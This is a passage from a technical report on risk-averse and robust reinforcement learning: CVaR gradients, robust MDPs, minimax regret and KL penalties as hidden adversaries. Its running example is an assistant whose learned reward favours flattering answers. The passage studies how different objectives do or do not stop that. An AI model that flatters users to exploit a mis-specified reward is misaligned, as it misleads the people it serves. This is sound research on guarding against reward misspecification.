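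The identity still works for evaluating a fixed policy, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed for so long. Methods that track the running total are unaffected, and Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition is correct for VaR. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, also constructed a decision process in which no single policy is optimal for every starting risk level, although the method was supposed to produce one. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

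### The CVaR policy gradient

Another approach is to adjust the policy directly, without dynamic programming. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the standard method and used it to train a Tetris player. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy N times and sort the returns.
2. Estimate the VaR by the return in position αN from the bottom, and call it v.
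3. For each run whose return R is at most v, multiply R − v by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken.
4. Add up the results, divide by αN, and move the policy's parameters in that direction.

Since R − v is never positive, the update makes the actions in the worst runs less likely, with the largest effect where returns are lowest. Ordinary policy gradients can subtract any constant from the return, because the constant affects only the noise. Here the constant has to be the VaR, to account for the way changing the policy moves the boundary between the worst runs and the rest. Tamar and colleagues show that the estimate can otherwise be arbitrarily far from the true gradient, even with unlimited runs. Subtracting the VaR makes the bias shrink at least as fast as 1/√N. They also prove convergence to a local optimum, assuming among other things that returns vary continuously.

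The method computes the gradient from only a fraction α of its runs. With 400 runs per update and α = 0.05, that is 20 runs, and the other 380 only help to locate v. The gradient estimate is therefore noisy, especially for small α.

Learning can also stop. If the lowest returns are all equal, R − v is zero for every selected run, so the gradient is zero too. With a pass-or-fail reward, this happens whenever the share of failures in the batch is more than α. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success", because the update leaves out the runs that show how to do better.

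Their Guarded Maze shows how this happens. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts 32 points on average. This path has a higher mean return than the long path but a lower CVaR at level 0.05. At one stage of training with the standard method, the agent met neither the guard nor the target in 90% of runs, and each of these runs returned exactly −32. The agent took the long path in as many as half the runs in a batch at some point in training, but none of these runs was ever among the worst 5%, so it never learned to prefer that path.

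Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the worst 5% of a large batch almost never includes a successful run. Greenberg and colleagues calculate that if each update uses 400 runs and the lowest quarter of returns are identical, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

### Getting past the stall

Greenberg and colleagues combined two remedies. The first, soft risk, starts training at α = 1, where the objective includes every run, and lowers α steadily to its target value over the first 80% of training. The second changes the simulator's settings so that difficult conditions, such as a guard with a high toll, come up more often, and then reweights the runs to correct for this. In the maze, the agent trained with soft risk alone learned the short path, because it learned to reach the target while it was still indifferent to risk. The agent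 got stuck when trained with harder conditions alone, but learned the long path when trained with both remedies.

In a driving game, the combination reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of runs (the CVaR at level 0.01) by 28% relative to the baselines. Even on this measure, an agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient did worse than one trained to maximize mean return. The main limitation is that developers must control at least part of the training environment, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

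Greenberg and colleagues call variation in the environment's conditions epistemic uncertainty. In this report's terms, it is outcome randomness, because even an agent that knew the 20% probability exactly would not know whether the guard would be there next time.

Newer methods use more of the data without controlling the environment. Return capping reduces every return above a cap to the cap, then maximises the mean, so every run can contribute. The cap is the VaR of the best CVaR policy, which the developer has to estimate. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add a second objective based on the low quantiles of the return, whose updates also use every run. They tested the methods in a similar maze with 20 runs per update. The standard gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping achieved high returns but did not settle on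 the safer path for every random seed. Luo and Delage's method quickly settled on the safer path for every seed. They have not proved that their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point, and they chose and modified their three test environments to make risk-averse behaviour easy to recognise.

### Reading risk from a learned return distribution

A learned return distribution makes a risk measure easy to compute. In the database example from the previous section, a QR-DQN critic with five quantiles should learn −1, 3.5, 8, 8 and 8. The estimated CVaR at level 0.4 is the average of the lowest two, 1.25, which equals the exact value. With two quantiles, the estimate would be 3.5. Marthe proves that, for measures such as CVaR, the error bound shrinks in proportion to the spacing between quantiles.

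A learned return distribution is one tool for optimizing a risk-sensitive objective, but it isn't required. The CVaR policy gradient, for instance, needs only a batch of sampled returns.

When a run involves several decisions, choosing in each state the action whose predicted return distribution has the highest CVaR may not produce the best policy. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites counterexamples by Lim and Malik in which this rule reaches neither the best static policy nor the best nested one. The rule ignores the reward already collected, so it can fail even when the predicted return distributions are accurate.

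### The three options at level 0.4

The assistant with three options makes only one decision, so these difficulties don't arise and we can compare the CVaRs directly.

| Option | Mean under H1 | CVaR at 0.4 under H1 | CVaR at 0.4 under H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tool call | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering answer | 8 | 8 | −10 |

Under H1, the learned reward, a risk-averse assistant still chooses flattery. Risk aversion even increases flattery's lead over the runner-up from 2 points to 3, because the plain answer replaces the tool call in second place. Flattery also wins at other risk levels, since its score is always 8 and the tool call's CVaR is never more than its mean of 6. With the entropic measure, the assistant would prefer the tool call to flattery only if it were risk-seeking, with λ above about 0.22.

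The optimal CVaR policy maximizes the average return over its worst 40% of runs. CVaR is also never higher than VaR, so at least 60% of runs return at least the CVaR. With flattery, every run returns 8. But these are all returns under H1. If H2 is the true reward, every run is worth −10, so the policy avoids the tool call's 40% chance of a 0 but is certain to incur a loss. To count this loss against flattery, the developers would also have to apply the risk measure to their beliefs about the reward.

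Human comparisons determine the reward on each prompt only up to an added constant. This constant cancels in comparisons between answers to the same prompt, but when CVaR is computed across many prompts, it can change which runs count as the worst 40%. A CVaR objective might then concentrate on prompts where the reward model happens to give every answer a low score, even the good ones.

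## How does a robust Markov decision process handle an uncertain reward?

The assistant with three options kept choosing flattery because every objective so far used only H1, the learned reward. A robust Markov decision process brings in the rival hypothesis as well. The developer specifies a reward uncertainty set, which contains every reward function considered possible, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case mean return:

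maximum over policies of [minimum over rewards r in the set of (mean return under r)]

Researchers often describe this max-min problem as a game. The developer commits to a policy, and then an adversary who knows the policy picks the reward in the set that gives it the lowest mean return. The adversary is imagined only to calculate a guarantee. If the true reward is in the set, the policy's true mean return is at least the worst-case value. The developer doesn't have to say how likely each reward is.

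If the set contains H1 and H2, the worst-case means are 5 for the plain answer, 6 for the tool call and −10 for flattery. The max-min policy therefore calls the tool.

### A linear program over occupancy measures

If the transition probabilities are known, the mean return is Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), where μ is the policy's occupancy measure. Grand-Clément derives the main results on uncertain rewards from the fact that this expression is linear in r. To find a policy's worst case, one solves a system of linear equations for μ and then minimises the mean return over the set of rewards.

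Choosing the best policy becomes a linear problem too, if one searches over occupancy measures instead of policies. The possible occupancy measures are the non-negative numbers μ(s, a) that satisfy, for every state s′,

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a)

Here p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The equation requires the discounted time spent in a state to equal the contribution from starting there plus the contribution from transitions into it. Any solution μ gives a policy that chooses action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b).

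With K candidate rewards r₁, …, r_K, the max-min problem is to choose μ and a number t so as to

maximise t, subject to t ≤ Σ μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for each i, and the equations above.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the plain answer, the tool call and flattery. H1 requires t ≤ 5a + 6b + 8c and H2 requires t ≤ 5a + 6b − 10c. The best solution is b = 1 and t = 6. Efficient methods also exist for many infinite sets, such as those defined by finitely many linear inequalities.

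Any policy that depends on earlier states and actions has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, which uses only the current state. So if the set of rewards is compact (closed and bounded), some stationary policy achieves the best worst case.

If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, the developer can guarantee as much by choosing a policy first as by choosing one after seeing the adversary's reward. In the example, the adversary can choose an average of H1 and H2 that gives H2 a weight of at least 1/9, which is enough to make flattery worth no more than the tool call. The best available option is then worth 6, which is also the max-min value.

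### Why the best policy may randomise

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state, but a max-min problem may not. Grand-Clément's example has one state and two actions. One candidate reward gives a point per step only for the first action, and the other gives it only for the second. A policy that always takes the same action has a worst-case return of 0. Choosing each action half the time earns an average of 0.5 per step under either reward, for a discounted return of 5 when γ is 0.9.

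If we average the two candidate rewards, both actions are worth 0.5, so every policy is optimal under the average, including the two whose worst case is 0. Training on the averaged reward therefore wouldn't reliably find the robust policy.

The example also depends on what the agent can observe. If it saw its true reward after the first step, it could keep the same action after a success and switch after a failure, for a return of 9.5. The standard theory assumes that a policy can respond to past states and actions but not to past rewards. That suits training on a learned reward, where the true reward never appears. (If the set is convex, observing rewards doesn't improve the worst case, because the adversary can choose the averaged reward, which reveals nothing.)

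Language models usually sample their tokens, so they can follow a random policy without any change to how they generate text. But a model trained to hedge in this way stops hedging if the developer has it always choose the most likely token.

### Why uncertain transitions are harder

Changing the reward at one state affects the return only through the time spent there, whereas changing a transition probability also alters how often the policy reaches later states. If reaching a reward takes two uncertain transitions, with probabilities p and p′, the return contains the product p · p′, so it is not linear in the unknown probabilities. The equations for μ also contain the transition probabilities, so the adversary's choice changes the set of possible occupancy measures.

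Researchers therefore usually use dynamic programming, which computes the worst case one state at a time. This is correct if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses separately for each state, or for each pair of state and action. For general sets of transition probabilities the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

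Making both rewards and transitions uncertain adds another difficulty when a reward depends on the next state, because its mean is then an unknown probability times an unknown reward. Suppose a step leads to a new state with probability λ, and earns λ if it does and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is λ², which is 0 when λ is 0 and 1 when λ is 1, but only 0.25 halfway between, so the possible pairs of mean reward and transition probability don't form a convex set. Grand-Clément proves that even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, even when the original set is convex and rectangular by state, because a fast method would also find the largest group of mutually connected nodes in any network, a well-known hard problem. For such sets, the difficulty disappears if rewards don't depend on the next state.

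A language model that writes a single answer has known transitions, but an agent that deals with customers and databases may face uncertain transitions as well as an uncertain reward.

### What rectangularity costs

Linearity makes rectangular sets unnecessary when only the reward is uncertain, but people often use them anyway. The simplest rectangular set gives each state-action pair its own interval of possible rewards. Since μ is never negative, the worst case for any policy sets every reward to its lower bound. The robust problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process with those lower bounds as its rewards. If all the intervals extend equally far below the learned reward, every reward falls by the same amount, which doesn't change which policy is best when there is discounting or when a response counts as one action.

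Separate intervals also ignore relations between errors. Suppose plan A has two steps whose rewards always add up to 8, without discounting, but the developer doesn't know how the total is split and thinks each step could be worth anything from 2 to 6. Plan B returns 6 for certain, so plan A is better under every reward the developer considers possible. But separate intervals allow both steps to be worth 2 at once, which gives plan A a worst case of 4, so the robust policy chooses plan B.

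Dynamic programming makes the same mistake even if the developer supplies the correct set. Working backwards, it assigns 2 to the second step and then another 2 to the first. In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that the robust version of Bellman's equation, applied to any reward set, solves the problem for the smallest set that contains the original and is rectangular by state. In a large state space, that set can be much larger than the original.

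Sets that aren't rectangular also have a drawback, because the best policy can depend on where runs start. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an unknown number t lies between 0 and 1. In one state, the agent can take a guaranteed 0 or an action worth 2t − 1. In another state, the best action is worth 1 − t. If every run starts in the first state, the agent should always take the 0, because t might be 0. If runs start in either state with equal probability, it should take the uncertain action half the time, which raises the worst-case mean from 0 to 0.25. The uncertain action helps because its value rises with t, which offsets the fall in the other state's value. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, so the robust answer to one prompt can depend on which other prompts users send.

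### Limiting the total error

Mannor, Mebel and Xu avoid assuming the worst case everywhere at once by letting the adversary move at most k parameters away from their expected values, in a model they call "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice". They showed that when only rewards are uncertain, one can compute the best randomised policy efficiently.

In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) found that the same problem is NP-hard for policies that don't randomise, even with two steps and at most one wrong reward. The developer wants to spread the probability of ending up in different final states as evenly as possible, so that losing the reward at any one of them reduces the expected reward only slightly. A randomised policy can split the probability in any proportion, but a deterministic policy always takes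 the same action in a given state, so the task becomes sorting fixed blocks of probability into equal piles. For the two-step case, Wu and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that guarantees nearly a fifth of the best possible worst-case reward. For longer problems with more errors, they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of it, unless P = NP.

Gadot and colleagues limit the overall size of the error instead of the number of errors. In the simplest case, the set contains every reward function for which the squared differences from the learned reward r₀ add up to at most α². The worst reward then has a formula:

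worst-case reward at (s, a) = r₀(s, a) − α · μ(s, a) / ‖μ‖

where ‖μ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared occupancies. The adversary spends most of its budget on the pairs that the policy visits most. Substituting this into the mean return gives

worst-case mean return = mean return under r₀ − α‖μ‖

The penalty is largest when a policy concentrates on a few pairs. Suppose an agent chooses once between options with learned rewards of 6 and 5, and α is 2. Always taking the better option has a worst case of 6 − 2 = 4. Taking it 69% of the time has a worst case of about 4.18, which is the best achievable. Gadot and colleagues call this frequency regularisation. (The next section takes up the wider link between penalties and adversaries.)

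The shape of the set determines what the penalty discourages:

| Set of possible rewards | Amount subtracted from the mean return | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| An interval of radius α(s, a) for each pair | Σ μ(s, a) α(s, a) | Avoids pairs with wide intervals |
| A ball of radius α(s) for each state | Σ μ(s) α(s) ‖π(s)‖ | Spreads its choices within each state |
| One ball of radius α for all pairs | α‖μ‖ | Spreads its visits over all pairs |

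In the table, μ(s) is the total occupancy of a state and π(s) is the list of action probabilities there.

Improving the policy greedily at each state doesn't work with a single ball, because every change in the policy also changes the penalty. Gadot and colleagues therefore use a policy gradient and recalculate the worst reward as the policy changes. They prove that in problems with finitely many states and actions, this method converges to the best robust policy and its error shrinks in proportion to 1 over the number of updates.

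They tested the method on a small problem by drawing 1,000 reward functions with correlated errors and averaging each policy's returns under the worst 5%, which is a CVaR across reward functions, not across runs. The single ball gave better results than separate balls for each state and was less sensitive to a badly chosen α. In two simulated control tasks, they penalised the agent for entering a region, then moved the region's boundaries after training. When the change was large, their method beat both a standard algorithm and one trained on varied rewards.

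It also beat the standard algorithm when the reward hadn't changed, so some of the gain may be a general benefit of regularisation. A single ball is also a crude description of a reward model's errors, because it limits their total size but doesn't capture which errors tend to occur together. A model that overrates flattery on one prompt probably does so on many others, but the ball doesn't distinguish that pattern from unrelated errors of the same total size.

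### Is the worst case too cautious?

A max-min policy can give up a lot of return to guard against a reward that is very unlikely. In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor object that such a policy may be mediocre under every reward in the set. It also depends heavily on the boundaries of the set, which people often choose arbitrarily. And it gives no special weight to the developer's best estimate of the reward, which may be nearly right.

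Their remedy is to maximise a weighted sum,

w · (mean return under the best estimate) + (1 − w) · (worst-case mean return)

When only the rewards are uncertain, one procedure can compute the best policies for all values of w, so the developer can see the whole trade-off before choosing. In a machine maintenance problem, moving from the policy with the lowest expected cost to the one with the lowest worst-case cost raised the expected cost from about 16.8 to 18.8 and cut the worst-case cost from about 29.3 to 25.7. With the three options, the weighted sum favours flattery only if w is above 8/9, which is the same as giving H2 a probability below 1/9, because H2 is flattery's worst case.

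### Minimax regret

Another reply is to judge a policy by its regret. A policy's regret under a reward is the best mean return that any policy could achieve under that reward, minus the policy's own. A minimax-regret policy minimises the largest regret over the set of possible rewards. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer this criterion because it penalises a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward. If a policy's largest regret is δ and the true reward is in the set, no other policy's mean return under the true reward is more than δ higher.

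The best option is flattery under H1, at 8, and the tool call under H2, at 6. If the assistant flatters with probability x and otherwise calls the tool, its regret is 2 − 2x under H1 and 16x under H2. The larger regret is minimized when the two are equal, at x = 1/9.

| Policy | Mean under H1 | Mean under H2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Tool call | 6 | 6 | 2 |
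| Flattery | 8 | −10 | 16 |
| Tool call 8/9, flattery 1/9 | 6.22 | 4.22 | 1.78 |

The minimax-regret policy flatters one user in nine. Its largest regret is 0.22 lower than that of always calling the tool, but its worst-case mean is also 1.78 lower. Developers who think flattery might do real harm would probably not accept that tradeoff.

Regret has one clear advantage for learned rewards, because a constant added to every value in a hypothesis cancels out. Human comparisons determine scores only up to such a constant, so a developer could add 20 to every value in H2 without changing the ranking of answers. Flattery would then be worth 8 under H1 and 10 under H2. Its worst case of 8 would exceed the tool call's 6, so the max-min policy would switch to flattery. The minimax-regret policy would not change. But regret does depend on scale. If the original values in H2 were ten times larger,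 the minimax-regret policy would flatter with probability 1/81.

When the developer has a short list of candidate rewards, minimax regret is also a linear program, because the developer can compute the best return under each candidate in advance. For general sets, minimax regret is much harder than max-min. Finding a policy's largest regret means searching over rewards and rival policies together, and the objective multiplies the two. *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) proved that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. Regan and Boutilier's exact method was practical only for small problems, though an approximation had an average error well under 10%. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Kim, 2012) later proposed a more efficient way to find the policies that are optimal for at least one reward in the set. *Minimax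 Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) developed a dynamic programming method that also covers uncertain transitions, but it is exact only when the uncertainties are independent.

Regret can also help developers decide what to ask people. Regan and Boutilier started with an interval for each reward and simulated a user who answered questions such as "is this reward at least 5?". Their method asked about state-action pairs that had wide reward intervals and that either the current policy or its strongest rival visited often. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The intervals still had 68% of their original total length, so most of the uncertainty had no effect on the choice of policy. In a larger problem about allocating computing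 resources, it asked about only 12% of the state-action pairs, while a similar method based on max-min asked about 68%. Unlike real raters, the simulated users never made mistakes. With the three options, only the reward for flattery is worth asking about.

### Percentile criteria

A developer who is willing to assign probabilities to the rewards can ignore the least likely ones. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, look for the policy with the highest value y such that

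P(mean return ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε

The probability in the percentile criterion is over reward functions, and the mean return already averages over runs, so the criterion is a value at risk applied to uncertainty about the reward. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that value at risk is more often applied to randomness within a decision process. When the required confidence is 100%, the criterion becomes the max-min problem, as *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out.

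The problem is NP-hard for general distributions over rewards, but efficient methods exist if the distribution is normal. The mean return is a weighted sum of rewards, so it is then normal too, and for ε = 0.05

y = average of the mean return − 1.645 · (its standard deviation across reward functions)

This formula accounts for correlations between errors. In plan A above, an error in one step's reward always cancels the error in the other step's reward, so the standard deviation of the total is 0 and there is no penalty. If all the errors are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, the penalty is 1.645σ‖μ‖, which equals Gadot and colleagues' penalty for a ball of radius 1.645σ.

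Like any value at risk, the criterion doesn't depend on how bad the excluded cases are. Suppose ε is 0.05 and H2 has probability 0.04. Flattery's y is then 8, so the policy flatters, however low flattery's value is under H2. If H2 has probability 0.1, flattery's y drops to −10 and the policy calls the tool, even though flattery's average over the two hypotheses is 6.2. Regan and Boutilier also object that a percentile gives no bound on the loss if one of the excluded rewards is true.

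### Guarding against bad luck as well

The max-min policy depends only on mean returns, so the tool call's 40% failure rate affects it only through the mean. A developer worried about both bad runs and a wrong reward can replace the mean with a risk measure and maximise its worst case over the set. At level 0.4, the worst-case CVaR is 5 for the plain answer, 0 for the tool call and −10 for flattery, and no random mixture of the options does better than the plain answer.

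| Objective | Chosen policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean under H1 | Flattery | 8 |
| CVaR at 0.4 under H1 | Flattery | 8 |
| Worst-case mean | Tool call | 6 |
| Largest regret (minimised) | Tool call 8/9, flattery 1/9 | 1.78 |
| Worst-case CVaR at 0.4 | Plain answer | 5 |

### When the true reward is outside the set

The guarantee of 6 for the tool call holds only if the true reward is H1, H2 or a weighted average of them. If successful tool calls expose customers' private data, so that each is really worth −20, the tool call's true mean is −12, which the max-min calculation does not show.

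If the set omits the true reward but contains one within e of it at every state-action pair, the true mean return is at most e/(1 − γ) below the guaranteed value, because the occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 per step could put the return up to 10 points below that value. For a single answer that receives one score, the shortfall is at most e.

Adding the privacy hypothesis to the set, with the other two options valued as in H1, would restore a guarantee. The max-min policy would then give the plain answer, with a worst case of 5. But adding a reward function can lower the guaranteed value and never raise it, and if the set includes a disastrous outcome for every option, no policy can guarantee a useful value. The protection a robust policy gives therefore depends on how the developer chooses the set.

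## Does risk aversion or a KL penalty already guard against a wrong reward?

A max-min policy needs a set of candidate rewards, which somebody has to build. Risk-averse and KL-penalised objectives, which developers already use, don't replace that set. Like a max-min objective, each equals the worst result that an imagined adversary could bring about. But the two adversaries have different powers, and neither can turn H1 into H2.

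### Risk aversion as a worst case over probabilities

Suppose an adversary can change how likely each run is, but can multiply no run's probability by more than 1/α. The lowest mean return it can reach is the CVaR at level α:

CVaR = minimum of (mean return under P′), where P′(run) ≤ P(run)/α for every run

Here P is the original distribution over runs and P′ is the altered one. The adversary lowers the mean most by multiplying the probabilities of the worst runs by 1/α until they add up to 1, and giving all other runs probability 0. The mean under P′ is then the average over the worst α fraction of runs under P. For the tool call with α = 0.4, the adversary multiplies the 40% chance of failure by 2.5, so the tool always fails and the mean is 0.

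The entropic risk measure has a similar form, with a charge in place of the limit. For a risk-averse (negative) λ,

entropic risk = minimum over P′ of [mean return under P′ + (1/|λ|) · KL(P′ ‖ P)]

With λ = −0.1, the adversary raises the tool call's chance of failure from 0.4 to 0.64, which lowers the mean return from 6 to 3.56. The penalty for changing the probability adds back 1.21, giving the 4.77 calculated earlier. Raising the chance of failure further would increase the penalty by more than it lowered the mean return.

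The probability of a multi-step run is a product of transition probabilities, so reweighting runs amounts to changing the transitions. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) applies this to the CVaR of a whole run. At each step the adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors it chooses. The product of these factors along any run may not exceed 1/α, so the adversary has one budget for the whole run.

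In the example of the assistant that makes two independent tool calls, each worth 10 with probability 0.6, the budget at level 0.4 is 2.5. The adversary can use all of it to make the first call certain to fail, but the second call then keeps its ordinary success rate, so the mean total is 6, which is the static CVaR. If the budget started afresh at each step, the adversary could make both calls fail, and the total would be 0, which is the nested CVaR. *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) generalises this second result by proving that optimising a nested coherent risk measure is the same problem as optimising the worst-case mean over a rectangular set of transition probabilities. Nested risk measures and rectangular sets are therefore excessively cautious in the same way.

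Osogami proved a matching result for the entropic measure, in which the adversary incurs a KL penalty at every transition. Because these penalties add up step by step, dynamic programming still works. Static CVaR, however, falls outside the standard theory of robust Markov decision processes because, as Grand-Clément points out, its adversary may choose transition probabilities that depend on the run's full history, with constraints linking different states and periods.

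### The adversary cannot change what an outcome is worth

These results also guarantee that a risk-averse policy's CVaR under the assumed dynamics is a lower bound on its mean return under any dynamics within the adversary's budget. For example, if the developers think the tool works 60% of the time but it really works 50% of the time, the chance of failure is 1.25 times what they assumed. That is the most that a CVaR at level 0.8 allows for, so the CVaR and the tool call's true mean return are both 5.

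No such guarantee covers a wrong reward, because the adversary changes only how likely outcomes are. Osogami's version lets the immediate reward be random, but the adversary can only change the probabilities of values the reward could already take. Under H1, flattery returns 8 on every run, so the mean stays at 8 however the adversary changes the probabilities.

When a language model writes a single answer, the adversary can reweight only the prompts and the policy's own samples. Protection against reweighted prompts can be useful. For example, if a tenth of the prompts are about medicine, a policy with a high CVaR at level 0.4 is also protected against that share rising to a quarter, as far as the learned reward can judge its medical answers. Reweighting samples is harder to interpret as correcting a modelling error, because the developer knows the policy's token probabilities. Protection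 against wrong transition probabilities matters more for an agent that depends on databases and websites.

If the developers scored runs at random, as described earlier, using H2 with probability p and H1 otherwise, the adversary at level 0.4 could raise H2's probability to 2.5p. With p = 0.1, flattery's CVaR falls from 8 to 3.5, below the plain answer's 5. The plain answer has the higher CVaR whenever p exceeds 1/15. If p is 0, the adversary can't raise H2's probability at all, so flattery's CVaR stays at 8.

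### A KL penalty as a worst case over rewards

The KL penalty looks more promising, because its adversary does change rewards. Let the adversary subtract an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response y, where a negative Δ is an increase. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that for any policy π

mean of r − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = minimum over allowed Δ of (mean of r − Δ)

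where the means are over responses from π. The adversary may use any Δ for which the mean of exp(Δ/β), taken over responses from the reference policy, is at most 1.

The proof for a single response is short. The adversary's gain beyond the penalty is

mean of Δ − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · (mean under π of log[π_ref · exp(Δ/β) / π])

The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the right-hand side is at most β times the log of the reference policy's mean of exp(Δ/β). The constraint makes that zero or less. So no allowed change costs the policy more than the KL penalty already charges. The two are equal when Δ = β log(π/π_ref), which makes the worst-case reward

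r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The adversary lowers the reward of responses that training has made more likely and raises the reward of those it has made less likely. It must do both because the constraint allows it to lower one response's reward only if it raises another's. With β = 1, a response that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3 points of reward.

The penalised score therefore gives a guarantee against some wrong rewards. If the adversary could have chosen the true reward, the policy's true mean is at least its penalised score. A larger β lets the adversary make larger changes, so the guarantee covers more rewards, but the penalised score is lower.

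In a related result, *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proved that any convex penalty on the occupancy measure corresponds to an adversary who can change the reward but is penalised for moving it away from the given one. The policy that is optimal with the penalty is also optimal without it for the reward the adversary chooses. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) starts instead from a set of rewards and derives the penalty, as in the frequency regularisation of the previous section.

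The details of the penalty affect which wrong rewards it guards against. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting randomly. In their example, a robot learns to push a puck to a goal, and a barrier is added after training. The policy trained with the bonus had learned many routes and often got round the barrier, while the policy trained without it almost always hit the barrier. They also proved that maximising the entropy-regularised objective maximises the worst-case return when an adversary can change the reward, and described this adversary as unable to lower any reward too much.

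Brekelmans and colleagues object that this adversary cannot lower any rewards. Its constraint contains no reference probabilities and requires the sum of exp(Δ/β) over all actions to be at most 1, so every Δ must be zero or negative. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards uniformly random actions differ only by a constant, so they produce the same policy. But the constant changes the score that the guarantee refers to, and with the KL version the adversary can lower some rewards. The robustness therefore depends on both the policy and the bound, and the same policy can have several bounds.

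### Why the same objective is also optimistic

For the best KL-penalised policy, the worst-case reward turns out to be the same for every response. That policy's probabilities are proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so the term β log(π/π_ref) equals r minus a constant. Subtracting it from r leaves only the constant, which is

best penalised value = β · log(mean under π_ref of exp(r/β))

This is a risk-seeking entropic risk measure, with λ = 1/β. Suppose one reference policy always writes responses that score 6, and another writes responses that score 0 or 12 with equal probability. Their mean scores are equal, but with β = 1 the best penalised value is 6 for the first and 11.3 for the second. The objective favours a reference policy with a high-scoring tail. (Q♯, a fine-tuning method covered in the next section but one, makes use of this identity.)

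The same objective can be both risk-seeking and a worst case because the two descriptions concern different choices. In the risk-seeking description, the choice is which policy to use. Optimisation starts from the reference policy's responses and shifts probability towards those with high scores, and the KL divergence is the penalty for shifting. In the worst-case description, the policy is already fixed and an adversary chooses the rewards. The KL divergence is then the most damage the adversary can do, and both calculations give the same number.

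In practice the optimism matters more, because the policy looks for high scores in the reference policy's tail whether or not they are correct.

Because the adversary chooses a reward that makes all responses equally good, every policy is optimal under that reward, including one that always flatters. Husain and colleagues' result that the penalised policy is optimal for the adversary's reward therefore holds here, but it doesn't distinguish that policy from any other. Unlike the others, the penalised policy is in equilibrium with the adversary's choice of reward.

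### The three options under a KL penalty

Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer 60% of the time, calls the tool 35% of the time and flatters 5% of the time. The tool call counts as its mean, 6, because the policy can't choose whether the tool works. Training on H1 with a KL penalty then gives these policies:

| Policy | Plain answer | Tool call | Flattery | Mean under H1 | Mean under H2 |
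|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 35% | 5% | 5.50 | 4.60 |
| β = 5 | 54% | 38% | 8% | 5.63 | 4.16 |
| β = 1 | 23% | 37% | 39% | 6.55 | −0.52 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8.00 | −10.00 |

The penalty limits how far the policy moves towards flattery but doesn't stop it from moving that way. Flattery has the highest learned reward, so its share is above 5% for every finite β, and in this example the mean under H2 is always below the reference policy's 4.6. No value of β produces the max-min policy, which always calls the tool and earns 6 under both hypotheses.

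This is because the adversary lowers flattery's reward by far too little to reach −10. At β = 1, it makes every option worth 5.94 by taking 2.06 points from flattery and 0.06 from the tool call, and adding 0.94 to the plain answer. At β = 5, every option is worth 5.56, which is not much closer to −10.

H2 lies outside the adversary's set for every β, because it lowers flattery without raising anything else. We can still bound the mean under such a reward by adding a large enough constant to all its values that the adversary could choose it, then subtracting that constant from the guarantee. For H2, this guarantees a mean of at least −9.07 at β = 1, where the lowest mean any policy can have is −10, and at least 0.45 at β = 5. Both bounds are correct, and the actual means are much higher, but a developer who had only the bounds would learn very little from the one at β = 1.

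The adversary's changes depend on how much more likely a response has become, not on how reliable its score is. If training doubles the probability of both a tool call and a flattering answer, the adversary lowers both rewards by the same amount, even though only the flattering answer's reward is in doubt.

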